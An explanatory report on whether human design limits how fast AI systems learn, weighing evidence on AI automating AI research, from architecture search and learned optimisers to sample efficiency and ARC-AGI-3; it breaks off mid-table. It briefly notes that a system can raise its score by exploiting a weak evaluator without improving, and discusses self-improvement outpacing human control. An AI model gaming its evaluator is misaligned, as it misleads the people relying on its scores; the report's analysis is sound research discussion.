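# Whether human design limits how fast AI systems learn, and the evidence on AI automating AI research

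## The claim and the terms needed to test it

AI research automation means AI systems doing work that AI researchers and engineers would otherwise do, from writing code to choosing experiments. On 30 November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported in its *Technical primer* that AI systems at AI developers now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects propose and test their own ideas. More capable AI can do more research, and that research can produce more capable AI. Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for this kind of loop, in which a system's improvements make it better at producing the next improvements.

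People disagree about how far the loop can go. One sceptical position combines three claims. The dependence claim is that AI systems still depend on people to make the decisions that go into their design. The learning-limit claim is that these decisions, rather than a shortage of data or computing power, limit how fast the systems learn. The speed claim is a forecast that no mechanism available soon will let AI systems improve themselves much faster than people improve them.

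Any of these can be true without the others. People might design every part of a system whose learning is limited by computing power rather than by their design. A system might need far more examples than a person to learn a new skill and still speed up research, because a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. Research might continue without any people and still slow down if the remaining improvements were hard enough to find.

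The learning-limit claim is about sample efficiency, which is how much a single model learns from each example or attempt, while the speed claim is about how quickly each generation of models overtakes the one before.

### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights, which hold what the model has learned. *Understanding AI*, an online introduction, uses versions of Meta's Llama model with 7 billion and 70 billion weights as examples.

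Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage. Developers collect and clean an enormous amount of text and other data. A program then gives the model a passage, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not yet reliably do what a user asks.

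Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a fault in a program, and something scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Somebody has to build a setting for each task and a way to score the result. After training, the developer tests the model on benchmarks (standard sets of scored problems) and for dangerous behaviour before releasing it to customers. The company's researchers often start using the model some time before its release, so it can help develop its successor before the public sees it.

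The weights normally stop changing at release. A system can then use what was in its training data and what a user supplies for the task at hand, but it does not build up skill over its lifetime as a person or an animal does. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in its report of an expert workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Experimental exceptions include test-time training, which updates the weights during use and is covered in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers.

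An agent is a model running in a loop. It observes the state of its task, takes an action such as running code, checks the result, and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. The scaffold (or harness) is the program around the model that runs this loop, including its instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules. Both people and the agent itself can read and edit the scaffold, so it is the easiest part for a system to rewrite. An evaluator is whatever determines whether a change counts as an improvement. It may be a set of software tests, a mathematical proof checker, another AI model, or a person.

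Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, where an evaluator defines "better". If the evaluator is weak, a system can raise its score by exploiting the test without actually improving.

### Good's argument, and three things called recursive self-improvement

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, made the classic argument for this idea in a 1965 paper, decades before any system could attempt it. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than any person could, that machine could design a better one again, and so on. Good concluded, as quoted by Toner and colleagues, that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

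Good's argument starts from a machine that is already better than people at everything, so it has little bearing on today's machines, which are better at some research tasks and worse at others. Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements don't have to get bigger or come sooner. Ever smaller improvements would fit his premises just as well as an explosion would.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the more exact sense of "recursive self-improvement" to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2001 and 2007 defined it as self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on some task. People now use the phrase much more loosely, for at least three different things, and many arguments about whether recursive self-improvement has "already started" come from confusing them.

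One is assisted research, in which AI helps people build AI, but a person picks the task and judges the result. An employee of a leading AI company told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made himself. Another participant, a successful machine learning researcher, said that on well-chosen tasks models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. These are anecdotes, and the second covers only well-chosen tasks, but nobody at the workshop seems to have doubted that people were using AI this way.

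Another is the bounded loop, in which a system proposes a change, measures its effect, keeps the change if the score goes up, and starts again, with no person needed in each round. The target stays fixed, and usually the search procedure does too. Speeding up a kernel, one of the small routines that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip, is a natural case because the computer can time the new version at once. *the low hanging fruit of ai self improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes such quickly checked work from research that needs broad conceptual understanding.

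Most published work is of this bounded sort. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counts 45 self-improving systems, of which 69% work towards a fixed target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. The method of improvement is almost always a fixed program too, so the loop does not improve itself. Chen and colleagues, who reviewed a much larger collection, also find that nearly all the papers study improvement against a fixed, external evaluator, typically with people auditing the outcomes. They caution that outsiders can see industrial practice only through what companies choose to publish, and that the most advanced work is likely to be at those companies.

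In the compounding loop, which Good had in mind, each round of improvement makes the next more productive, so the gains grow or the same gains take less and less time.

A small experiment shows how a system can be the first two of these without being the third. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (October 2026) describes A-Evolve-Training, an AI system assigned to improve a 30-billion-parameter language model. Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques and used earlier results to decide how to approach later experiments. A machine learning researcher would otherwise do this work, so it counts as assisted research. It is also a bounded loop, since the system ran repeated rounds and a benchmark measured the result. But the gains were modest, and nothing in the account suggests that the improved model made the next round of research go better.

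Suppose, for example, that a system adds 4 points to its benchmark score in the first round, then 2, then 1, with the gain halving each time. Every round improves the score without human involvement, but the total gain will never exceed 8 points, however long the system runs.

AISI's primer reserves "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, with no human intervention needed. This is a reasonable definition for a body concerned with human oversight, but it is based on who does the work, not how fast the work goes. A fully automated laboratory could run into diminishing returns, and a laboratory where people still chose the projects could see its gains grow every year. Chen and colleagues call self-improvement open-ended when a system changes the standards or methods of improvement as well as itself. People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is near may therefore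 be using different definitions.

### Who holds what

Few dispute that AI research still depends on people. AISI says in the primer that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The institute also wrote to the British Prime Minister that month. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had not yet recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model. People disagree about how long this dependence will last and how much human involvement slows progress in the meantime.

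Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea that AI will start producing better and better AI by itself is "nonsense". He pointed out that self-improving programs have existed for decades, such as those using reinforcement learning or evolutionary computation, which breeds better solutions by variation and selection. Carrying out the research that a more powerful successor needs is far harder, he argued. In his view, a system cannot recursively self-improve unless it can also improve its own training and hardware, and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

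Bentley is right that bounded loops are not new, but his conditions are more questionable. Better training methods can raise what a developer gets out of the chips it already owns, so a system that never touched hardware might still speed up progress for a while. Whether it could do so by much, or for long, is an empirical question that his short email to a journalist could hardly settle. He is also arguing against AI systems that improve "by themselves", which does not rule out a large speed-up with people still in charge. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, made the related point in the same article that if people hand over responsibility gradually, there may never be an obvious last model that humans built.

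Paul Christiano makes the opposite forecast in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Christiano, who helped to invent a standard method of training models on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two as AI automates AI research. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues took a position between the two in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They think that rapid progress towards full automation has empirical support, but that it is less clear how much this will accelerate capabilities. They can doubt that AI will keep depending on human design and still be unsure how fast it will improve, because these are separate claims.

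The CSET workshop is the best guide to why informed people end up so far from each other. It brought together participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and those with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced systems. The other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some key areas. Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works, and they describe four:

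- In the explosion picture, AI takes over a growing share of the research, and the boost to productivity climbs from perhaps 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold and beyond, clearing each bottleneck as it appears.
- In the fizzle picture, automation also keeps growing, but the research yields too little to drive further gains, and capabilities level off early.
- In the Amdahl's law picture, which takes its name from a rule in computer science, the tasks that AI cannot do set the pace for everything else.
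- In the expanding pie picture, progress keeps calling for new kinds of human contribution that AI cannot yet make. It may be very fast all the same.

In the Amdahl picture, if AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Automating half the work only doubles the pace. A tenfold gain requires AI to do nine tenths of the work, or more if its share takes any time. The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks. People who expect an explosion and people who expect an expanding pie would both reject that assumption, for opposite reasons.

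New evidence may not settle this easily. At the time of the workshop, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take that as a sign of limited general intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. Similarly, optimists see a rising share of automated tasks as momentum, while sceptics suspect that AI is only using up the tasks that are easy to specify and check. The participants broadly agreed that explosion-like scenarios are possible and justify preparation now, but they disagreed on how likely such scenarios are. Their discussion took place in July 2025, before most of the company figures that people now argue over.

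AISI, with later evidence and access to some company data, has become more concerned. It wrote in its letter that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The institute described itself as highly uncertain, and it allows in the primer that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Inc. Russia lists three obstacles from the letter: scarce computing power, a lack of new training data, and the inability of models to interpret ambiguous results on their own. Only the last involves a need for human judgement, and the other two could slow research even if people had little part in it.

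### What counts as "much faster" and "near-term"

Whether the speed claim is true depends on how its terms are defined. The natural baseline is the pace of progress when people did nearly all the research themselves, and acceleration is the present pace divided by that baseline. Here "much faster" means at least ten times the baseline, or a year's progress in about five weeks. Tenfold is also the first large step in the CSET workshop's description of an explosion. Doubling is too low a bar because METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has already estimated a rough doubling from internal company data, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), and few people would call that an explosion.

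Any such threshold is partly arbitrary. An acceleration of four or five times would not refute the speed claim under this definition, but it would still fit four or five years of progress into one, enough to matter to anyone trying to test or regulate the systems. The size of a measured or predicted acceleration therefore matters as much as whether it crosses the threshold.

"Near-term" means by the end of 2028, about two years from now. That period covers Christiano's forecast of a year or two and OpenAI's announced goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A mechanism counts as available only if some developer has it working on real AI research by then. A design on paper would not be enough, nor would a loop that runs well only on a benchmark.

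## Which parts of an AI system people still design

The dependence claim is easiest to check one decision at a time. A developer must decide on a model's objective, its architecture, the rule that updates its weights, its training data, its reinforcement learning tasks and rewards, the tests it must pass, and whether to release it. Researchers have tried to automate several of these decisions, with mixed results. It also matters who drew up the options, because a program that picks the best of a thousand designs may be choosing from a set that people specified.

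### Objective and architecture

The objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve. For pretraining, people chose the accuracy of the model's predictions. Software measures it an enormous number of times, but does not determine whether prediction accuracy is the right objective.

The architecture is the arrangement of calculations inside the model, including how many layers it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Most large language models use some version of the transformer, which researchers at Google designed by hand and published in 2017.

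Attempts to automate architecture design are older than that. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller wrote a layer-by-layer description of an image-recognition network. Software then built the network, trained it and measured its accuracy on images held back from training. The software adjusted the controller to be more likely to produce descriptions like those of the accurate networks, and the cycle repeated. The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). It took three to four weeks, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the field.

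The best network had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. That was 0.09 percentage points better than the previous best network of a similar type, and it ran about 5% faster. This was a real achievement for a machine starting from scratch, but Zoph and Le's own comparison includes a human-designed network with a lower error rate, 3.46%.

People had also decided what the controller could choose from. For each layer, it picked one of four heights and one of four widths for the filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the image, and one of four options for the number of filters. That makes 64 options per layer, so a 15-layer network could take 64¹⁵ forms, or about 10²⁷, before counting the possible connections between layers. All of these are image networks made from the same few parts, so the controller could not have produced a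 transformer.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested how much clever search methods add by picking designs at random from a human-made menu and giving up early on the poor ones. Their random search reached an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, against a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading method that also trained a controller. Another leading method, DARTS, still beat random search, though by less than earlier comparisons had suggested. Li and Talwalkar did not rerun the 2016 system, so their results don't show how random search would compare with it. But if nearly random picks from a menu give an excellent network, the people who wrote the menu probably did much of the design work.

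Language models can now produce less restricted designs because they can write new code, whereas the controller could only fill in a fixed template. In *Language Modeling by Language Models*, Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) built a team of AI agents that searched the literature, proposed architectures, criticised each other's proposals and wrote the code. The agents produced 1,162 new designs, and the best of them beat known architectures such as GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine common benchmarks. The models tested had only 14 million to 350 million weights. A 70-billion-weight Llama model has 200 times as many weights as the largest of them, and designs that do well at small sizes do not always keep their advantage at large ones.

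*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop that ran for 1,773 experiments, and claims 105 state-of-the-art architectures. All the experiments were on linear attention, a family of designs that reduces the computation needed to process long texts. People chose that field, and the system was free to choose designs only within it.

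In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs both the starting architecture and the menu, which a conventional algorithm then searches. The model thus takes over the part of the design that seems to have mattered most in the earlier work. People still supply the task and the score used to choose the winning architecture.

### The rule that updates the weights

During training, software calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error. An optimiser then uses the gradients to adjust the weights. In the simplest version, the new weight is *w* − *αg*, where *w* is the old weight, *g* is its gradient and *α* is a step size that somebody has to choose. Widely used optimisers such as Adam and Muon use more elaborate formulas, which people also devised.

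A learned optimiser replaces the formula with a small neural network, *U*. The new weight is *w* − *U*(*g*), where *U* takes in the gradient *g*, usually with other information about how training is going, and outputs a change. Researchers train *U* by using it to train many other models and adjusting it to reduce those models' error.

In the biggest attempt, Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google (2022) used about 4,000 TPU-months of computing to train VeLO, a general-purpose optimiser (a TPU is Google's own AI chip). On a benchmark of 83 small tasks, VeLO trained every model faster than Adam did with a tuned step size, and was more than four times as fast on about half of the tasks. In principle, users didn't have to tune anything.

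However, VeLO fell behind ordinary optimisers on models with more than about 500 million weights and on training runs longer than about 200,000 steps. In one of two tests with a simulated four-legged robot, the robot learned only to stand still. Metz and colleagues attributed the failures to how little these jobs resembled the practice tasks, only a few of which involved models with at least about 25 million weights. People had written the program that generated those tasks and had favoured quick ones to save computing time.

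An independent evaluation, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023), was more critical. It compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimisers on four standard training jobs. The hand-designed optimisers ran on their default settings, which should have favoured VeLO, but VeLO was neither consistently better nor faster. It also needed tuning after all, because users must tell it how many steps to expect and the results depended heavily on that number.

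Learned optimisers have improved a lot since then, largely because people have designed them better. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes one that took 4.5 GPU-hours to train, over half a million times less chip time than VeLO, although the chips differ, so the comparison is rough. It learned from images of 8 by 8 pixels and still worked on a language model with 1.3 billion weights. Moudgil and colleagues achieved this by simplifying the network, standardising the size of its output and borrowing a step from Muon. They also went back to letting the user choose the step size, because an earlier version that tried to learn it had failed on large tasks.

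By July 2026 learned optimisers were close to matching hand-designed ones but had not replaced them. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, first trained their optimiser to copy a hand-designed one, then gradually let it depart from that design. It beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. At 1.3 billion weights Muon did better, though the learned optimiser still beat AdamW, a common variant of Adam. They write that hand-designed optimisers "remain the dominant choice in practice".

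### A reinforcement learning rule found by machine

Machine search has done better with the rules for reinforcement learning. Oh, Hessel and colleagues wrote in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) that it was still an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts, such as the value function, which estimates how much reward an agent can expect from its present situation. In 2025, some of the same researchers published a much stronger result in *Nature*.

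In ordinary reinforcement learning, people decide what an agent should predict, such as how much reward an action will bring. They also write the loss function, the formula that determines how the agent's experience changes its weights. Researchers at Google DeepMind loosened both constraints (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025). Their agents made extra predictions that nobody had assigned a meaning, and a neural network called the meta-network replaced the human-written loss function. The meta-network started out random, so at first it was useless for learning.

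In the inner loop of the search, a large population of agents practised, each in its own environment, and used the same meta-network to update their weights. In the outer loop, software estimated how well the agents were doing, calculated which small changes to the meta-network would have made them do better, and applied those changes. Over many rounds, the meta-network, which started out random, became an effective learning rule.

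Oh and colleagues ran this search on 57 Atari games, producing a rule they call Disco57. They then used Disco57, unchanged, on ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, and on DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Adding ProcGen and DMLab-30 to the search produced a second rule, Disco103. They also tried both rules in three environments that neither search had used: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

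They report that the machine-found rule beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several of these benchmarks. It also worked for agents with many more weights than those used in the search. The games were "unseen" in the sense that they were not used to discover the rule, but the agents still had to learn each game by playing it. The result therefore shows how well a new agent learns, which makes it more relevant to the learning-limit claim than a high score from an already trained agent.

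This is good evidence that the rules people had written for such games were not the best possible. It also supports part of the learning-limit claim, since replacing a human-designed part with a machine-found one improved learning, at least in some games. It is much less clear how far this extends to language models. The outer loop needs a huge number of attempts, and a game scores each one automatically. Finding a rule this way would take far more time and human effort for research tasks that run for days and need a person to judge the results.

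People also set the limits of this search by choosing the games, using the games' scores to measure success, and designing the outer loop, which did not improve itself. Oh and colleagues found that the rules got better as the environments became more numerous, varied and complex, but a person or another system still has to make those environments.

### Data, tasks, tests and release

People choose the sources of pretraining data and decide what to exclude. Automated filters do much of the sorting and can score a billion documents that nobody will read. Developers also use models to write additional training text. For both tasks, people normally write the instructions or pick the examples that define good text.

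AI tools have taken on more of the work of making reinforcement learning tasks. The company employee at the CSET workshop who used them to generate around a thousand environments handed over most of the labour but presumably still decided which skills the environments should teach. People's role in designing rewards varies more. Software can score attempts at mathematics and programming, but developers often use another model to judge essays or advice, and people provide the criteria or example ratings on which its judgements are based.

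To evaluate a trained system, people choose which abilities and dangers to test for and what counts as an acceptable result, while software runs the tests and models grade many of the answers. Agents can rewrite their own scaffolds in response to the scores, but the scores come from a test that people chose. The company's managers decide whether to release the system, and they have to weigh the test results against commercial pressure and the law. An AI system can write the report they read and argue for one option, but it is not legally responsible for the decision.

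### Does human design hold learning back?

The best-known argument that human design limits how fast AI systems learn is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that the same pattern has recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while, but then progress stalls and a more general method overtakes it by using far more computing power. In chess, programs built around human understanding of the game lost to programs that relied on massive search. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, where the winning programs also learned through self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation, which in the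 long run favors methods that can use more of it.

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) calls the usual approach "manual" AI, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and hope that somebody will later fit them together. Clune lists dozens of these blocks and asks how many more are missing. Clune's alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn as much of the design as possible. It would learn architectures, learn the learning algorithms themselves, and generate its own training environments. Clune considered the environments the hardest of the three and the least studied.

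Clune gave two reasons to believe this could work. One was the history of computer vision, where researchers first programmed everything by hand, then designed the features and let machines learn how to use them, and finally let machines learn the features too. The other was evolution, a simple process without a designer that produced the human mind. Clune thought this path was more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, but he was highly uncertain and said researchers might still have to supply some of the basic materials.

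In 2025, Sutton and David Silver, a co-author of the work on the machine-found rule, wrote the essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", which is mainly about data. They argued that systems that learn from human text are limited by what people already know, and that future agents should learn mostly from the results of their own actions. This complaint is separate from the other two, because a company could switch from human text to experience and still use an architecture and an optimiser that people designed.

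All three arguments leave people with something to design. Sutton wants researchers to stop building in what they know about chess or language and instead build in general methods for discovering such things, which somebody has to devise. He also writes that building in human knowledge "always helps in the short term", so his essay is weak support for the claim that human design must be slowing AI down now. He predicts an eventual plateau but doesn't say when it will come.

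In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an article in *Der Spiegel*, Schlak (2026) describes a June conversation with Zitong Yang, who defended a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford in March 2026 and was about to join OpenAI. According to Yang, people still decide what the AI should improve. A fully self-improving system could be told only to develop a superintelligence and work out all the smaller tasks itself, which Yang thinks today's models cannot do. He also says AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results, and he calls verification "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems. Schlak reports that AI writes more than 80% of the code at Anthropic, but developers have to check it line by line because too much of it does not work.

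The two points have different consequences for speed. If a person takes a day to choose a target and the machine then works on it for a month, removing the person would save about 3% of the time. If the machine needs only an hour, the person's day accounts for nearly all of the total time. So Yang's first point may matter little now and a great deal later, even if the AI gets no worse at learning.

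Poor judgement is a more direct threat to learning, since a system that rewards its own mistakes will learn to repeat them. Human checkers help correct this, so removing them would make the AI more independent but probably make its learning worse. Verification can't be the whole problem, however. The error of the model being trained gives an exact measure of an optimiser's success, yet learned optimisers still performed worse than Muon at the largest size tested. They had not been trained on anything like the real task.

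Clune is more optimistic than Yang. He told Schlak that solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refining, and he put the chance of a self-improving AI at around 10% within two years and 50% within five. He is not a neutral forecaster, because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build such an AI. Even by his estimate, success by mid-2028 is unlikely.

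None of this shows that a system designed by people must learn slowly. To show that, someone would have to replace a human-designed part with a machine-found one and get faster learning from the same data and computing power. The rule from Oh and colleagues comes closest to doing this, in games. The learned optimiser from Huang and colleagues beat AdamW and Muon on small language models, but at 1.3 billion weights it beat only AdamW. Evolution, Clune's example of learning without a human designer, needed what he calls "unfathomable amounts of computation" to produce humans.

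## How fast current systems learn compared with people

A system can learn quickly by one measure and slowly by another. The learning-limit claim is about one measure, sample efficiency. The time a system takes to learn also depends on how many examples its computers can process at once, and the computing power it uses largely determines what the learning costs.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind announced in 2017, shows how much these measures can differ. It started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. After about four hours, it was playing better than Stockfish, then the leading chess program. The full training run took nine hours and 44 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many, so AlphaZero learned very little from each game. It finished within a day because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's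 AI chips to play games in parallel.

AlphaZero could learn from 44 million games of chess because chips can play a game very quickly. One experiment with a large language model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and no company could run 44 million of those. Needing a lot of examples would therefore hold back an AI system doing AI research much more than it held back AlphaZero.

### A child and a language model

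A child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). BabyLM is a contest to train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023), an entry to the contest, attributes the figure to research that estimated a child's exposure at 2 million to 7 million words a year.

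The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open model, in December 2024. Newer models have overtaken it, but it is a useful comparison because DeepSeek published enough about its pretraining for readers to calculate all three measures. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about three quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 11 trillion words.

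| | Child up to age 13 | DeepSeek-V3 | Model compared with child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | under 100 million | about 11 trillion | at least 110,000 times as many |
| Time | 13 years | about 55 days | about 85 times faster |
| Energy | about 2,300 kWh | up to 1.9 million kWh | up to about 800 times as much |

This comparison uses energy as a proxy for computing power because there is no agreed way to count a brain's calculations. The estimate assumes 20 watts for the brain and 700 watts for each chip at full load, and excludes cooling. More recent models can be trained on even more text. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, about 270,000 times the amount allowed for the child.

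Published estimates of how much more data language models need than children vary a lot. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, say that models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. The report on the second BabyLM contest gives a range of 100,000 to a million times. The lower range fits models trained on 100 billion to a trillion words, and the higher range fits those trained on 10 trillion or more, so the estimates probably differ largely because they count different models.

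The ratio also doesn't account for differences in what the model and the child learn, or what they learn from. DeepSeek-V3 learned several languages, a lot of programming and much of what people have written about science and law, and no 13-year-old knows all of that. But the child can see the things that words refer to, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* acknowledges that this kind of information may play a large role in how children learn language.

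The BabyLM contest makes the comparison fairer by training models on about as much text as a child encounters. Its main tracks limit entrants to either 100 million or 10 million words. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning entries in the first contest beat models trained on trillions of words. Those entries used LTG-BERT, an architecture that people had designed to learn more from limited data.

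This is evidence for the learning-limit claim, since a model with a better design learned more from each word. The evidence is limited because the contest's tests concern language, especially grammar, and a model that does well on them may still be useless for writing software or planning an experiment. The result also suggests that part of the gap comes from developers' priorities, as they had little reason to use less text while plenty was available.

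### Why a released model stops learning

Developers usually keep a model's weights fixed after release for practical reasons. They tested the weights they released, and further training could make those tests out of date. The same weights also serve many people, so something the model learned from one customer could appear in its answers to another, or a malicious user could teach it something harmful. New training can also damage old skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

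The model can still learn from its context, the text that the software around it supplies with each request, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. If a user pastes in the rules of an invented card game, the model can play it. The weights stay the same, but the rules are now part of the input for every response. Once the conversation ends, the software stops supplying that text, so the next user would have to provide the rules again. Context also has a maximum length, so a long enough task won't fit.

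One way around this is to save notes and put them back into the context later. Agno, which makes software for building AI agents, tried this with puzzle games from a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. Agno reports that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37% on its own and 96% with notes from GPT-5.6, a stronger OpenAI model. Agno was testing its own product, and the notes may have contained much of the solution. But the result shows that one model's lessons can help another without anyone changing the weights.

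### Attempts to let models keep learning

Test-time training temporarily changes a model's weights for one task. If a puzzle comes with three solved examples, software makes many variations of them, for instance by rotating the pictures or swapping the colours, and trains the model on these before asking for the answer. The technique was the breakthrough in a 2024 competition on ARC-AGI-1, a set of picture puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a handful of examples. It reached 53.5% on the private puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competition. The 2025 winners combined it with training on machine-made practice puzzles to score 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

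The winning score on ARC-AGI-2, which gives a few examples per puzzle, rose to 91.25% in 2026. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) attributes that year's progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation at test time, which can include extra reasoning as well as extra training. However, software for test-time training typically restores the original weights before the next puzzle, so the model doesn't improve from one puzzle to the next.

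*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduces SEAL, a method meant to make the changes last. A model reads a new passage and writes study notes on it. Software trains the model on those notes, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the text again. Reinforcement learning then favours the kinds of notes that led to better answers. With this method, the model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone.

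When the researchers gave SEAL one passage after another, its performance on earlier material gradually fell as the changes accumulated, although it didn't collapse. A follow-up method, *STABLE* (2025), checks each change for signs of forgetting and then accepts it, scales it down or rejects it. SEAL takes a lot of computation, because the only way to judge a set of notes is to train on it and run the test. Somebody also has to supply questions with known answers.

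Researchers at Google have tried to build lasting memory into the architecture. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as a set of learning problems, one inside another. Their design, HOPE, has a part that modifies itself and a memory whose components update at different rates, so that slow ones can hold on to old knowledge while fast ones take in new material. They describe their results as promising on continual learning (learning new things without losing old ones) and on several other kinds of task. The results are still some way short of a commercial model that improves at its job every week.

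In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, complained that you can't just tell an agent something and expect it to remember. He considers this one of the main things holding AI back, and expected it and several other problems to take about a decade to solve. After six months in a job, an employee knows which colleague to ask and which shortcuts always fail, while an agent has only its original training and whatever notes somebody has kept.

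A good reply to this is that copies of a model can pool what they learn. If a company runs 10,000 copies and each attempts ten tasks a day, it will have records of about 9 million attempts after three months. It can use the best of these to train the next model, and every copy of that model will benefit. The company's systems learn this way even though no individual copy learns anything lasting, with a delay that depends on the time between model generations.

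The reply is more convincing for AI research than for most jobs, because an AI developer owns the records of its own experiments, whereas a hospital or law firm may refuse to share its files. Even with those records, a person or an AI system must still sort the good attempts from the bad, and knowledge that matters in only one office would be a tiny part of the training data. Karpathy's objection is therefore strongest for jobs that depend on private or local knowledge, and is a weaker reason to expect slow progress inside an AI company.

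### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, compares how much experience models and people need. It consists of 135 simple games on a grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but is not told the rules or even the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them had completed on their first encounter.

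The score depends on how many actions the model takes. For each level of a game, the foundation ranks the people who finished by how few actions they took, and uses the count from someone near the middle as the human baseline, *h*. A model that takes *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a model can earn only a small bonus for beating the baseline.

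*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a study of the benchmark, points out that these rules don't penalize reasoning. A model could think for an hour before every move without losing a point. The benchmark therefore measures almost only how much experience a model needs with a new game, and doesn't count clock time or computing power.

A score of 100% also doesn't represent the average person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the foundation's records to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible because the baseline includes only people who finished a level, and many testers got stuck.

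The best model scored 0.37% at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation was then comparing models with the second-best of the ten players. The best of the same models scored 0.50% under the easier baseline the foundation adopted in April.

Scores then rose very quickly. The table shows results on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation keeps unpublished and uses to test commercial models. The months show when the foundation listed each model. The standard harness is the same simple program for every model, while the alternative uses context-management features provided by the model's developer.

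| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Developer's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
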